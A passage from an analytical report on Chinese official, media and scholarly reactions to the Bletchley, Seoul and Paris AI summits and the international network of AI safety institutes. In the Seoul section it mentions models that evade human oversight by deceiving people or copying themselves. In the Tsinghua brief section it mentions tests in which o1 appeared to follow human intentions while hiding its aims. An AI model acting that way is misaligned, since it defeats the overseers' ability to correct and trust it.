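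This is a prediction about later rules, and the column gives little evidence from Bletchley for it. The Declaration allows countries to classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, so it is a weak tool for imposing one country's standards. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS thought Britain had chosen the lowest common denominator so that governments with very different interests could take part.

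A complaint about the drafting has better support. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reported that governments had agreed on the text before the summit opened. China could have negotiated in the preceding weeks, so this does not show how much it contributed. *Beijing Review* did not pursue the question.

The column is also the most dismissive of the dangers that Britain had made the subject of the summit. The columnist wrote that for most people an AI rebellion "still seems like a sci-fi plot", and that the leading countries' unfair advantage was a more realistic concern. Wu had himself called for human control, so he could hardly have shared that view without contradicting himself.

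### A useful summit, but the wrong place

Other experts did not object to the summit but thought the UN was better suited to the work. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who had briefed the UN Security Council in July, took part in the summit as a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He also sat on the national expert committee for AI governance, so he was close to officials but did not speak for them.

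About a week after the summit, Zeng told *Global Times* in Chinese that the next meeting would be more complete if organisers invited 40 or more countries, and that real inclusiveness took the courage to listen to more voices. The hosts had already heard this criticism in his summary of a roundtable at Bletchley. The interview is in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* ("The first AI summit closes: can the Bletchley Declaration prevent an 'AI mutiny'?"; Cui and Chen, 2023), published on the newspaper's sister website, Huanqiu.

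Zeng granted that the summit had not been "a meeting of the West alone" (translation), but he thought only the UN was truly suitable for the deepest and most inclusive kind of AI governance. He complained about how few countries were present, not about how China was treated. Inviting a dozen more governments would have addressed that complaint, but even a very large summit would not have satisfied his preference for the UN.

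The same Huanqiu report quotes Liang Huaixin, a scholar of international relations at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Liang said that AI governance was still at the stage of forming initiatives and lacked binding rules that all sides accepted. The problems that needed such rules included Western countries' control or "capture" of "relevant platforms" (相关平台). Liang probably meant technology platforms rather than summits, because the phrase comes between opaque algorithms and the division of commercial profits. The remark is therefore weak evidence of an opinion on Bletchley.

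In *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), an English-language Global Times interview published on 9 November, Zhang Linghan, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the Declaration an important step. She also said that UN bodies were the most likely to build consensus, though it was too early to know what form an international regulator would take. She had just joined the UN's advisory body on AI, which gave her an institutional reason to prefer the UN.

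Zhang's account of the Declaration is too generous. She credited it with proposing international mechanisms for AI safety research, supervision and education. The text supports an international research network, but it leaves supervision to each country and proposes nothing on education. She also found China's principles in it, including the equality of sovereign states. The Declaration does call for human-centred and fair AI, but the closest it comes to sovereign equality is allowing for national circumstances.

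Others outside China shared the preference for the UN. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the summit and described the UN as an inclusive and universal platform for AI governance, according to the United Nations. Hall and Ray, also from outside China, criticised the summit's narrow participation. Eight governments from the Global South took part, but they found that European and American institutions dominated the rest of the guest list. A Chinese expert could therefore have reached Zeng's opinion independently of any ministry.

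### Four texts side by side

A comparison of the Declaration with three Chinese media reports shows what readers of each would have learned. The Xinhua and *Global Times* reports, of 1 and 2 November, are in English. The Huanqiu report, which includes Zeng's interview, is in Chinese.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Xinhua (English) | Global Times (English) | Huanqiu (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
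| **Catastrophic frontier risk** | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | A general call to manage technological risk | Catastrophic risk in the opening sentence, without details | "Huge risks" from misuse and control problems, with malicious code and false answers as examples |
| **Who was admitted** | A list of 28 countries and the EU, and a promise to bring in more | China's participation only | 28 governments as signatories, Dowden's remark on closed sessions, and Qin's "small circle" | Prominent guests, including Wu, and Zeng's request for 40 countries or more |
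| **The UN** | Only in the name of the UN's development goals | No mention | No mention | Guterres as a guest, China's proposal for a UN-based institution, and Zeng's preference for the UN |
| **Developing countries** | Help with capacity building | More representation, and smaller gaps in technology and governance | More representation, with China as a voice and an example | No mention |

The English *Global Times* reported in its opening sentence that the signatories agreed AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity", but they had acknowledged only a potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Xinhua did not mention catastrophic risk. None of the three Chinese reports mentioned the Declaration's concern about biotechnology.

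The Declaration distinguishes deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. Huanqiu's report oddly translates the second danger as *wuyishi kongzhi* (无意识控制), literally "unconscious control". In the report, Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains it as hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data gives false but convincing answers. Hallucination is a real problem, but a much smaller one than losing control of a powerful system. Although the headline mentions an "AI mutiny", the report mostly covers present-day accidents and errors, such as an industrial robot that killed a worker in South Korea because it could not tell him from a box of produce.

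The texts also differ over what developing countries need. The Declaration's signatories offer them help to build skills and use AI for development, while the Chinese delegation wanted them to have a larger part in governing AI. Both requests appear in the Initiative, but the summit met only the request for help. Huanqiu does not mention developing countries, which is odd because they were the delegation's most repeated theme. Zeng's call for more countries comes closest to mentioning them.

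The Declaration refers four times to "existing international fora" without naming the UN. A Chinese official could take the phrase to include the UN, while a British official could take it to mean the G7. This ambiguity helped both accept the text, but it left unanswered the question that mattered most to Zeng and Zhang.

### Different audiences or real disagreement

Some of these differences may come from editors choosing what each audience should see. The closed sessions are the best example. The English *Global Times* and *Beijing Review* carried complaints about them where foreigners would read them, while Huanqiu told Chinese readers that prominent people had gathered and did not mention any exclusion. China had a reason to embarrass its hosts abroad and to show its own public that it had been an honoured guest.

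Timing could also explain why Huanqiu left out the story of Wu's exclusion. By the time its report appeared, the science ministry had announced Wu's attendance on the second day, which made the story much weaker. But *Beijing Review* repeated it even later, so an editor who wanted to print the story still could. The evidence does not rule out either explanation.

A difference in audience cannot explain the preference for the UN, however, because Zeng expressed it in Chinese and Zhang in English, within days of each other, in two editions of the same newspaper. Chinese editors also did not consistently hide talk of extreme danger from foreigners. *China Daily* told its English readers that some scientists feared for "humanity's very existence". *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (Tang, 2023), in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, quoted a European commissioner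 who wanted China's help with "really big global catastrophic risks".

Real disagreement explains more of what the experts said, though editors can choose which of them to quote. Li thought that a model for governing AI risk had officially taken shape, while Liang Huaixin thought that governments were still forming initiatives. Qin saw an American circle of allies against China, whereas Zeng, who had attended, did not think the meeting belonged to the West alone. Liang Xiao treated rebellious AI as science fiction, but Zeng had warned the Security Council of human extinction four months earlier.

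Li and Qin disagreed less than their placement in the *Global Times* report suggests. Li was assessing the text and Qin the guest list, so each could have accepted the other's point. The newspaper used their separate judgements together because it wanted to present China as both indispensable and badly treated.

A firmer test would compare the same expert's comments on the summit in both languages, but these articles do not include such a pair. They also come from different days and reporters, and official policy limited what any of the experts could say. But it still left room for Chinese experts to praise the Declaration, call the sessions a small circle or prefer the UN, and *Global Times* and its sister website printed all three opinions within ten days.

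## Seoul and the network of safety institutes, 2024: the fear of a Western bloc

Chinese commentators had more to object to in the Seoul summit of May 2024 than in the Bletchley summit, but they published much less about it. China attended only the ministers' day and did not adopt the ministers' statement. At the leaders' session, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. In November 2024, a researcher at Tsinghua University published a detailed analysis of that network, forecasting that it would help split AI governance into rival camps.

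### Two documents without China

The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea published. Its parties were the seven members of the G7, the group of rich democracies, plus the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. According to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced plans on the same day to bring the institutes together in San Francisco later that year.

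A critic could easily call this a Western group, and even observers who did not object to it came close to doing so. CSIS wrote that safety institutes were multiplying "among advanced democratic countries". The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP attributed the leaders' declaration simply to the G7 in *China's Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024), its report on a Chinese company that signed a safety pledge at the summit.

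A much wider group of countries signed the ministers' statement of 22 May, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) gives two examples of the risks the signatories had in mind: a model that helps non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

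Chinese official bodies recognised similar dangers. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covered loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*, 2025). No Chinese source explains why the government did not adopt the Seoul text.

China's absence from the two documents needs separate explanations. China could not join the network's founding statement because it was not invited to the leaders' session. It could presumably have adopted the ministers' statement, since even some governments not listed as participants did so.

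The official account of what the Chinese delegation did in Seoul comes from the UK government, which reported that China had "engaged" in the discussions on safety, including on areas for collaboration before the Paris summit. A newsletter item from the consultancy Trivium China, *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), compared China to a guest who comes to the party but refuses to have fun.

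### A quiet week in Beijing

Foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin held a press conference every day from 21 to 24 May, but there is nothing about the AI summit in the English transcripts. The only question on AI on 21 May came from a Bloomberg reporter, who asked about talks between Chinese and American officials in Geneva the week before (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 21, 2024*, 2024). Wang replied that China gave equal emphasis to development and security and was ready to work with the United States.

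AI does not come up in the transcripts for 22, 23 and 24 May. On 23 May Wang announced that Premier Li Qiang would meet the leaders of Japan and South Korea in Seoul, at a separate summit from the one on AI.

Spokespersons mostly answer what reporters ask, and neither Chinese nor foreign reporters asked about the AI summit. The ministry said more in September 2024, when Seoul hosted REAIM, a separate summit on military AI. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) reports that ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described China's participation. China did not endorse that summit's main document either, so not endorsing a document does not by itself explain the ministry's silence on the AI summit.

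Searches found no Xinhua or *Global Times* articles on the May summit, though search indexes have gaps and a short item may exist. *China Daily* covered the summit in two neutral reports by Yang Han in Hong Kong. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (2024) reported the new network and listed the countries involved, but did not mention that China was missing.

Yang's second report, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024), mentioned the Chinese company's pledge and noted that the summit had drawn doubts because fewer countries took part than at Bletchley. Yang left out the ministers' statement, and so did not tell readers that China had not adopted it.

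Even Concordia AI, which had attended the Seoul summit, mentioned it in its review of 2024 only for the company pledge. The review gave far more space to China's other AI diplomacy that year, including a July meeting in Shanghai of ministers from more than 30 countries and a Chinese UN resolution on capacity building that over 140 countries co-sponsored. It also noted that the director of the US AI Safety Institute had taken part in the Geneva talks. So a week before the network's founders left China out, Chinese officials had met the head of the institute that would soon host the network.

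The silence on Seoul fits resentment and indifference equally well, so it does not support any of the three readings. It is some evidence against the idea that Beijing campaigned publicly against the summit.

### The Tsinghua brief

Gao Longxu (2024) wrote *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("A look ahead to the meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes") for Tsinghua's CISS shortly before the institutes met in San Francisco. The brief is part of the centre's series on foreign work on AI and international security. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the centre, reviewed it with Dong Ting and Sun Chenghao. Their review gives it more weight than one researcher's column, but CISS is a university centre and the brief contains no policy advice.

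The main text does not mention China. Gao refers to "non-Western countries" and "non-alliance countries" (translations) and leaves readers to infer that China is one of them.

Gao takes the dangers of frontier AI seriously. The brief warns that people could misuse advanced models to develop biological and chemical weapons, and it cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model showed that it could appear to follow human intentions while hiding its real aims. Gao therefore wants compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, before developers deploy a model. Up to this point the brief fits the cooperation reading.

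Gao also expected a great deal from a two-day meeting:

- several multilateral agreements, perhaps with some binding force
- shared intelligence and a joint emergency response to AI incidents
- mutual recognition of safety tests, and work on standards with bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)
- common labels for AI-generated content
- new guidelines on data protection, possibly modelled on EU law
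- a global statement of principles for governing AI safety.

The first effect discussed in the analysis is better coordination. If governments agreed on how to test models before release, they would duplicate less work, and companies operating in several countries would spend less on compliance. Gao doubted that the whole world could agree on one set of rules. The brief instead predicts a layered system, with common rules for high-risk uses such as military security and public infrastructure, and room for each country to regulate ordinary commercial products in its own way.

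#### From coordination to a bloc

Gao uses the term bloc formation (阵营化) for coordination among some countries that shuts out the rest. According to the brief, the G7 countries had already begun to form a framework at Bletchley and Seoul, and San Francisco might consolidate it. Gao thought common regulatory standards, linked laboratories and shared information would create a technical network that excluded outsiders and helped Western countries keep their dominance in core technology.

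Gao expected the bloc to have a "core circle" (核心圈层) and an "outer circle" (外围圈层). Western countries in the core circle would share technology and information more closely, while countries in the outer circle would face stricter checks before getting access to technology.

The technical barriers would arise if the network sorted AI models by risk and asked for more safety testing and transparency at the higher levels. Gao thought such a system would give Western countries a reputation for strict regulation and subject developers elsewhere to more cumbersome procedures. Other countries would then have to choose between following the alliance's rules and developing AI in their own way.

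This is the weakest part of the argument. The same tests would apply to Western developers, so they would burden others more only if the members designed them unfairly or limited access to the testing. Gao does not show that either was likely. The network also had no legal powers, and the brief does not explain who would enforce its standards. Governments might refuse to buy or admit models that had not passed the network's tests, but Gao does not discuss this.

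Gao also gives little evidence for a bloc. All 19 of Gao's notes cite English-language works, many of them from American think tanks. The passage on bloc formation has only one note, which cites an article on European AI regulation, and Gao gives no source for the two circles.

Before the network existed, Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023) had already listed bloc formation among the problems of internet governance, in *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systemic dilemmas and the choice of direction"). Gao probably applied this familiar criticism to the network rather than drawing it from the network's documents.

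The brief connects two complaints that Chinese writers on Bletchley had mostly made separately, that the club was exclusive and that Western countries were writing the rules. In Gao's account, Western countries write the rules through the club, because its members set technical standards that everyone else has to live with. The 2023 SIIS report had described a similar path from a small circle to international rules, but mainly through diplomacy, while Gao focused on laboratories and model tests.

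#### Governance involution

Gao's last prediction is about "governance involution" (治理内卷). *Neijuan* (内卷, "involution") is a popular Chinese term for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. Gao expected governments to compete this way over AI, holding more high-level meetings and announcing more policies to attract international attention and show results at home. Gao also expected countries with few resources to copy the same general framework without the means to put it into practice.

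Gao also expected governments that wanted influence to organise their own "competitive summits" (竞争性峰会), whose overlapping agendas would waste resources and fragment policy. Symbolic declarations would spread because they are easier to agree on than detailed rules.

The prediction of involution is hard to reconcile with the prediction of a bloc, because summits that produce mostly empty declarations are unlikely to produce standards strict enough to keep foreign models out. Both predictions could come true if a small group did the real testing while larger meetings issued statements, but Gao does not make that argument.

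### Excluded or keeping its distance

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, from November 2024, was the joint work of 15 institutions, including CICIR, CAICT and an institute of CASS. The researchers complain that some countries "build exclusive blocs" and create barriers to development. They name neither the Seoul summit nor the network, so the complaint is poor evidence of what they thought of either.

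They list the UN, the G20 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) as multilateral platforms, but put the Bletchley summit in a section on national policies, as an example of Britain's wish to "enhance its global influence". The classification is consistent, since they also file China's Shanghai conference under national policies. But it presents a declaration that China had endorsed as a British achievement, and they do not mention the endorsement.

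The 15 institutions wanted some of the same things Gao expected from San Francisco. They asked for a risk assessment framework and standards that would work across countries, and for emergency contacts between major powers. But they wanted the framework and standards to come from the UN and to take account of developing countries' interests.

They also give a role to "security research networks", which they call "important participants" in AI governance but rank below the UN and bodies such as ISO and the World Internet Conference, which is headquartered in Beijing. If "security" here translates *anquan* (安全), the phrase could include the network of safety institutes, though it is too general to be sure. If it does include the network, the researchers accepted it as a helper but not as a maker of rules.

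The third text, *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), is an opinion article that *China Daily* published on 5 November. It discusses the network directly, describing it as an important step towards multilateral cooperation that could simplify compliance with safety rules. Li Xuan and Li Xing, who teach at universities in Zhejiang and Guangdong, attribute China's absence from the network to the country's "intention to distance itself" from Western-centred efforts to set global norms.

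Their main evidence is the July conference in Shanghai, which drew nearly 1,000 foreign guests and produced a declaration supporting the UN as the main platform for AI governance. They conclude that China no longer just follows international rules and is "joining the ranks of rule-makers". They also insist that China must not be excluded from making AI norms.

The article therefore treats China's absence both as China's own choice and as something others might wrongly impose on it. The facts of May 2024 suggest that China was excluded from the network. The Shanghai conference shows that China wanted its own forum, but not that it would have refused a seat in the network.

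China did lack an obvious body to send, a problem Elmgren and Guest raised in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* during the week of the San Francisco meeting. But Australia was a member from the start despite having no institute, and announced one only in November 2025.

China set up CnAISDA in early 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes this as an attempt to "take a seat at the table", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China wanted to keep its distance.

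Li and Li were also more confident than Gao. In the brief, Gao described countries outside the network as recipients of standards written by others. Li and Li thought China had enough economic and technological strength to help write them.

### How the forecasts turned out

The institutes met on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). Several of Gao's forecasts are specific enough to check against that meeting and later events.

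| Gao's forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members would cooperate on testing frontier models | They carried out a joint test for the San Francisco meeting and more in 2025 | Correct |
| Agreements with some binding force and a joint emergency response | Members adopted non-binding statements | Wrong |
| Common labels for AI-generated content | Members promoted research on the subject but set no common label | Wrong so far |
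| A firmer alliance around the G7 | Kenya joined the network, and the G7 split at the Paris summit | Mostly wrong |
| Technical barriers for countries outside the network | Individual governments set barriers of their own | Wrong about the source |
| More summits with little effect | Meetings multiplied, but their effect is hard to measure | Half confirmed |

#### Testing and the change of names

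In San Francisco the members adopted a mission statement and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. They also presented their first joint test, of a Llama model from the American company Meta. Gao correctly predicted that testing would be central, but this was easy to foresee because the founders had announced a network for safety science. The emergency response system and the data protection rules did not appear.

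The forecast about common standards was more reasonable than the result suggests. Adan and colleagues, who supported the network, also wanted its members to work towards agreement on safety practices, so a Chinese observer could expect common standards without being hostile.

The institutes then changed their names and aims. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks included assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and guarding American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

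These changes are evidence against Gao's view that the network would grow into a framework for governing AI. Its members kept measuring and testing models but dropped "safety" from the network's name, and its most powerful member openly opposed many foreign rules. Chinese readers could easily miss the British change from "safety" to "security", because *anquan* means both.

#### The bloc and the barriers

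The membership only partly supported Gao's forecast of a bloc. Most members were rich allies of the United States, and China was still outside when the network took its new name. DigiChina had found in February 2025 that China's part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests remained uncertain. But Kenya was also a member, which does not fit a Western alliance against the rest of the world.

Stronger evidence against the forecast came in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement. The bloc's two leading members had split from their allies within three months, so the bloc was not imposing common rules on anyone.

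The closest match to Gao's circles was an export rule that the United States issued on its own. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with 18 close partners at the top and China at the bottom. The tiers did not follow the network's membership, since Singapore and Kenya were members but were only in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

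Other barriers also came from individual governments. The United States blacklisted a Chinese AI research institute in 2025, a move that The Wire China (2025) expected to make international work on AI risks harder. In September 2025 the renamed American centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. This is closer to what Gao feared, because a former safety institute was using tests to warn customers away from Chinese AI. But only one member produced the evaluation, and it did not base it on a standard agreed by the network.

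Gao correctly expected more obstacles for Chinese AI but misjudged their source, so a reader of the brief in 2024 would have watched the network's meetings for new barriers and paid too little attention to US export controls.

#### More summits

The number of meetings did grow. In 2025 the leaders of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, adopted a declaration on AI (Hairsine, 2025, *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*). Gao's worry was evidently not limited to Chinese scholars, since Hodes, in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, reviewed the summits from Bletchley to India and asked whether all the declarations were building anything durable.

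China helped make this forecast come true. Li Qiang had opened a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" in Shanghai in July 2024, about six weeks after Seoul and four months before the brief, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). Gao does not discuss whether it was a competitive summit. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its delegation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cited in a speech, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*.

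It is harder to judge whether these meetings had little effect. The network's joint tests count against Gao's forecast, because they were practical work that came out of a summit. But there is no good evidence on whether poorer countries copied rules they could not enforce.

Xiao Qian, one of the brief's reviewers, was still arguing for more talks in September 2026. Her article *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety") supported a new government dialogue on AI between the two countries and called for practical cooperation alongside competition. Because she had only reviewed Gao's forecasts, the article does not prove that she had changed her mind.

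## Paris, February 2025: how officials and media read a summit that the United States and Britain would not endorse

China had a better place at the Paris summit of February 2025 than at Bletchley or Seoul. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) pointed out that Zhang far outranked the head of China's Bletchley delegation. China endorsed the summit's main statement, while the United States and Britain refused to. Chinese officials hardly mentioned the refusal, but newspapers and scholars discussed it more freely and mostly blamed Washington.

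### What Beijing wanted from the summit

During Xi's visit to France in May 2024, China and France issued a joint declaration on AI in which China said it was willing to take part in the Paris summit. Donald Trump had not yet won the US election, so China's reason for agreeing was not to fill a gap left by Washington. But China did not announce Zhang's trip until 7 February 2025, and the change of government in Washington may have influenced its choice of such a senior official.

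Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian used the French summit to direct governments towards a UN agreement and a Chinese conference. On February 7, 2025, he said China hoped for more exchanges with all sides, consensus on cooperation, and progress in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 UN agreement that covers AI governance among other things. He also invited all countries to the 2025 World AI Conference in China to help shape a governance framework "based on broad consensus" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025).

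In China, Zhang was responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety, and in 2024 he had toured robot makers, a car company and AI firms. Geopolitechs described him as seeing AI mainly as a tool for industrial development. He was a better fit for a summit on putting AI to use, as Paris was, than for one on dangerous models, but Beijing did not explain why it chose him.

### Zhang's speech and the ministry's account

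Zhang spoke on 10 February. According to the official summaries, he called AI a driving force of a new technological and industrial revolution and presented the Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution to governing it. He asked countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits and improve global governance. Xinhua reported that he invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month, while CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) reported an invitation to the World AI Conference. He may have issued both invitations. The summaries contain no opinion of the summit itself.

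On 12 February, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the Paris summit. He said that participants had praised China's progress in AI and its principles for governing it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). According to Guo, the summit's statement also contained praise for China's work on the UN resolution on capacity building and listed the World AI Conference as a milestone. He said China's decision to sign showed its positive attitude towards developing and governing AI.

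According to *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), the statement had six main priorities, including AI that is open, safe and trustworthy. Guo described none of them at the briefing, where journalists heard what the summit had done for China's reputation but little about what the signatories had agreed.

The official account barely mentioned frontier risk. Zhang spoke of "opportunities and challenges" and of safeguarding security, and Guo said that China took the safety and security of AI seriously. Neither the summaries nor the ministry's briefings of 7, 10 and 12 February mention model testing or human control, both of which Wu Zhaohui had asked for at Bletchley. The summaries may have left out what Zhang said about them, as Xinhua's report on Wu's speech had done. Guo was answering questions about diplomacy, and no reporter asked him about dangerous models.

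### Bletchley and Paris compared

| | Official statements on Bletchley, 2023 | Official statements on Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive groups** | Ambassador Zheng Zeguang included China's opposition to "exclusive groups" in his summary of the Initiative | No mention; Guo opposed ideological lines and the misuse of national security |
| **Developing countries** | The delegation asked for them to have a larger part in governing AI | Guo stressed capacity building, open-source AI and access to AI services |
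| **The UN** | Xinhua's report on the delegation did not mention it | Lin wanted progress on the Global Digital Compact; Guo cited China's UN resolution |

Guo repeated the Initiative's criticism of drawing ideological lines but dropped its criticism of exclusive groups. He instead criticised "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology, which are complaints about export controls and similar policies. A government can do all of these things without holding a summit or excluding anyone from one.

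On developing countries, the emphasis moved from a say in governance to practical help, which China was now offering and on which it had sponsored a UN resolution. The law scholar Zhang Linghan, who attended the Paris summit, still called for more representation and equal rules, as the Initiative had, in comments to *Global Times* that the Guangdong news site Newsgd carried in *World leaders seek common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025).

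The UN had become more prominent partly because officials could now cite the Compact and China's resolution, neither of which existed when the Bletchley summit met. Lin's remarks suggest that the ministry did not object to a summit outside the UN as long as the summit helped carry out UN decisions.

### The reply to Vance

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "authoritarian regimes" were using AI to control their citizens and subsidising cheap technology for export. The news agency AFP asked Guo to respond to this and to the American refusal to sign the statement. His answer did not mention Vance, the United States or the statement.

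Guo's answer to AFP was slightly shorter but used nearly the same sentences as one he had given two days earlier, before Vance spoke, when *China Daily* asked him about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*). The change in wording since the Initiative is therefore weak evidence of what the ministry thought about Paris in particular.

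Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) used its headline to present the recycled sentence as China's comment on Vance's remarks. The article noted that Guo had "reiterated" the position, but anyone who read only the headline would have imagined a much more direct reply.

Guo was less restrained about other American policies. At the same briefing, he accused the United States of severely violating trade rules with its tariffs and told it to "take a hard look at itself" over the origins of COVID-19. A month earlier, when the United States issued new export controls on AI, he had also named it, accusing it of overstretching national security and "maliciously" suppressing China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). In February he repeated the charge about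 national security without saying whom he meant. Perhaps the ministry wanted to avoid a quarrel over a summit that had gone well for China, but Guo gave no reason.

### How the media explained the refusal

Xinhua's *AI summit calls for intl' efforts to establish open, inclusive governance framework* (2025) reported briefly and neutrally that the United States did not endorse the summit because it thought excessive regulation could stifle a growing industry. It also quoted Rémi Bourgeot, a French researcher, who said that the major powers were more interested in the technological race than in rules, and that coordination would probably come once AI was more mature. On his account, the refusal was part of a general problem rather than a specifically American fault.

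Neither the Xinhua roundup nor *China Daily*'s *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) mentioned that Britain had also refused. Britain's position was harder to fit into a story about a country that disliked regulation, because it did not share Vance's fear that governments would regulate too much. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) quoted a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer as saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

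Diplomacy could also explain the omission. Foreign Minister Wang Yi was about to visit Britain for a strategic dialogue, on a trip that began on 12 February. But the state media outlets CGTN and *Global Times* reported the British refusal that week, so there was evidently no general instruction to hide it.

*Global Times* offered the harshest explanation. Its article said that the two countries had not immediately given their reasons, then quoted Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who called "hegemony" the main barrier to the advancement of AI. Shen said that a hegemonic mentality was dividing efforts to cooperate. The article gives no evidence for this motive. "Hegemony" is a standard Chinese criticism of the United States, and it does not obviously explain Britain's objections.

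Gong's comment, published on 1 March in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, was more critical of the summit. Gong warned that the refusals pointed to a more fragmented world, and wrote that the summit had seemed partly a competition for leadership in AI. Vance wanted American technology to remain the "gold standard". But Gong also quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that global leadership was "still up for grabs", and Gong described France's efforts to attract AI investment to Europe. In this account, the European hosts were competing for power much as Washington was, and only China was thinking of humanity as a whole.

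The contrast is too flattering to China, and Gong did not ask whether China was competing as well. Zhang's speech opened by describing AI as a driver of industrial change, and he oversaw the ministry responsible for industry.

No *People's Daily* commentary on the refusal has turned up. A limited search is not enough to conclude that the newspaper was silent.

### Defending cooperation more than the summits

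Chinese media presented their country as a defender of international cooperation on AI, but showed less attachment to the AI summit series. Cao's report, for example, cited analysts who believed that the American absence from the Paris statement had given the Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". They promoted this Chinese document rather than arguing that the summits now needed China's support.

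On the second day of the Paris summit, the *China Daily* editorial *Cooperation vital to keep the genie in the bottle* (2025) dismissed the outcomes of the earlier summits in "London" (Bletchley Park) and Seoul as "only symbolic". The description is odd, because China had endorsed the Bletchley text, but fair in that neither summit had produced binding rules.

The editorial expected more of Paris because the meeting was "solution-oriented", and expressed hope that it would open a new chapter in global AI cooperation. A Chinese editorial on *Global Times*' sister website, Huanqiu, used the same phrase in its headline, *希望巴黎峰会开启全球AI合作新章* (2025) ("Hoping the Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation"). The two outlets may have been following a common line, or one may have copied the other. Either way, Chinese and foreign readers received a similar message, which had not been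 true of the coverage of Bletchley.

After the summit, Xinhua's *Collaboration, consensus key to inclusive AI* (2025) also supported the Paris statement's call for open and accessible AI. This is a weaker form of the cooperation reading, because the cooperation advocated in the Paris commentaries was mostly about spreading the technology rather than addressing frontier risk.

### DeepSeek enters the story

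DeepSeek had released a powerful, freely available model a few weeks before the summit, and said the model had cost much less to train than its rivals' models. The summaries of Zhang's speech do not mention the company, but most of the longer press accounts do.

The Huanqiu editorial made the fullest argument, contrasting DeepSeek's cheap training and open-source release with the older approach of spending heavily on computing power and keeping models closed. It quoted an unnamed British scientist as saying that people did not have to listen only to the big companies of the American West Coast and that a global dialogue was needed. The editorial concluded that "DeepSeek fever" reflected China's sense of responsibility in the worldwide AI boom.

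English-language reports relied on similar comments. Xinhua quoted Aiman Ezzat, head of the French consultancy Capgemini, who praised DeepSeek for using less energy. Gong quoted Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, who said DeepSeek had shown that all countries could be part of AI. Cao quoted Andy Mok, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, who called the company an example of China's wish to provide "global public goods".

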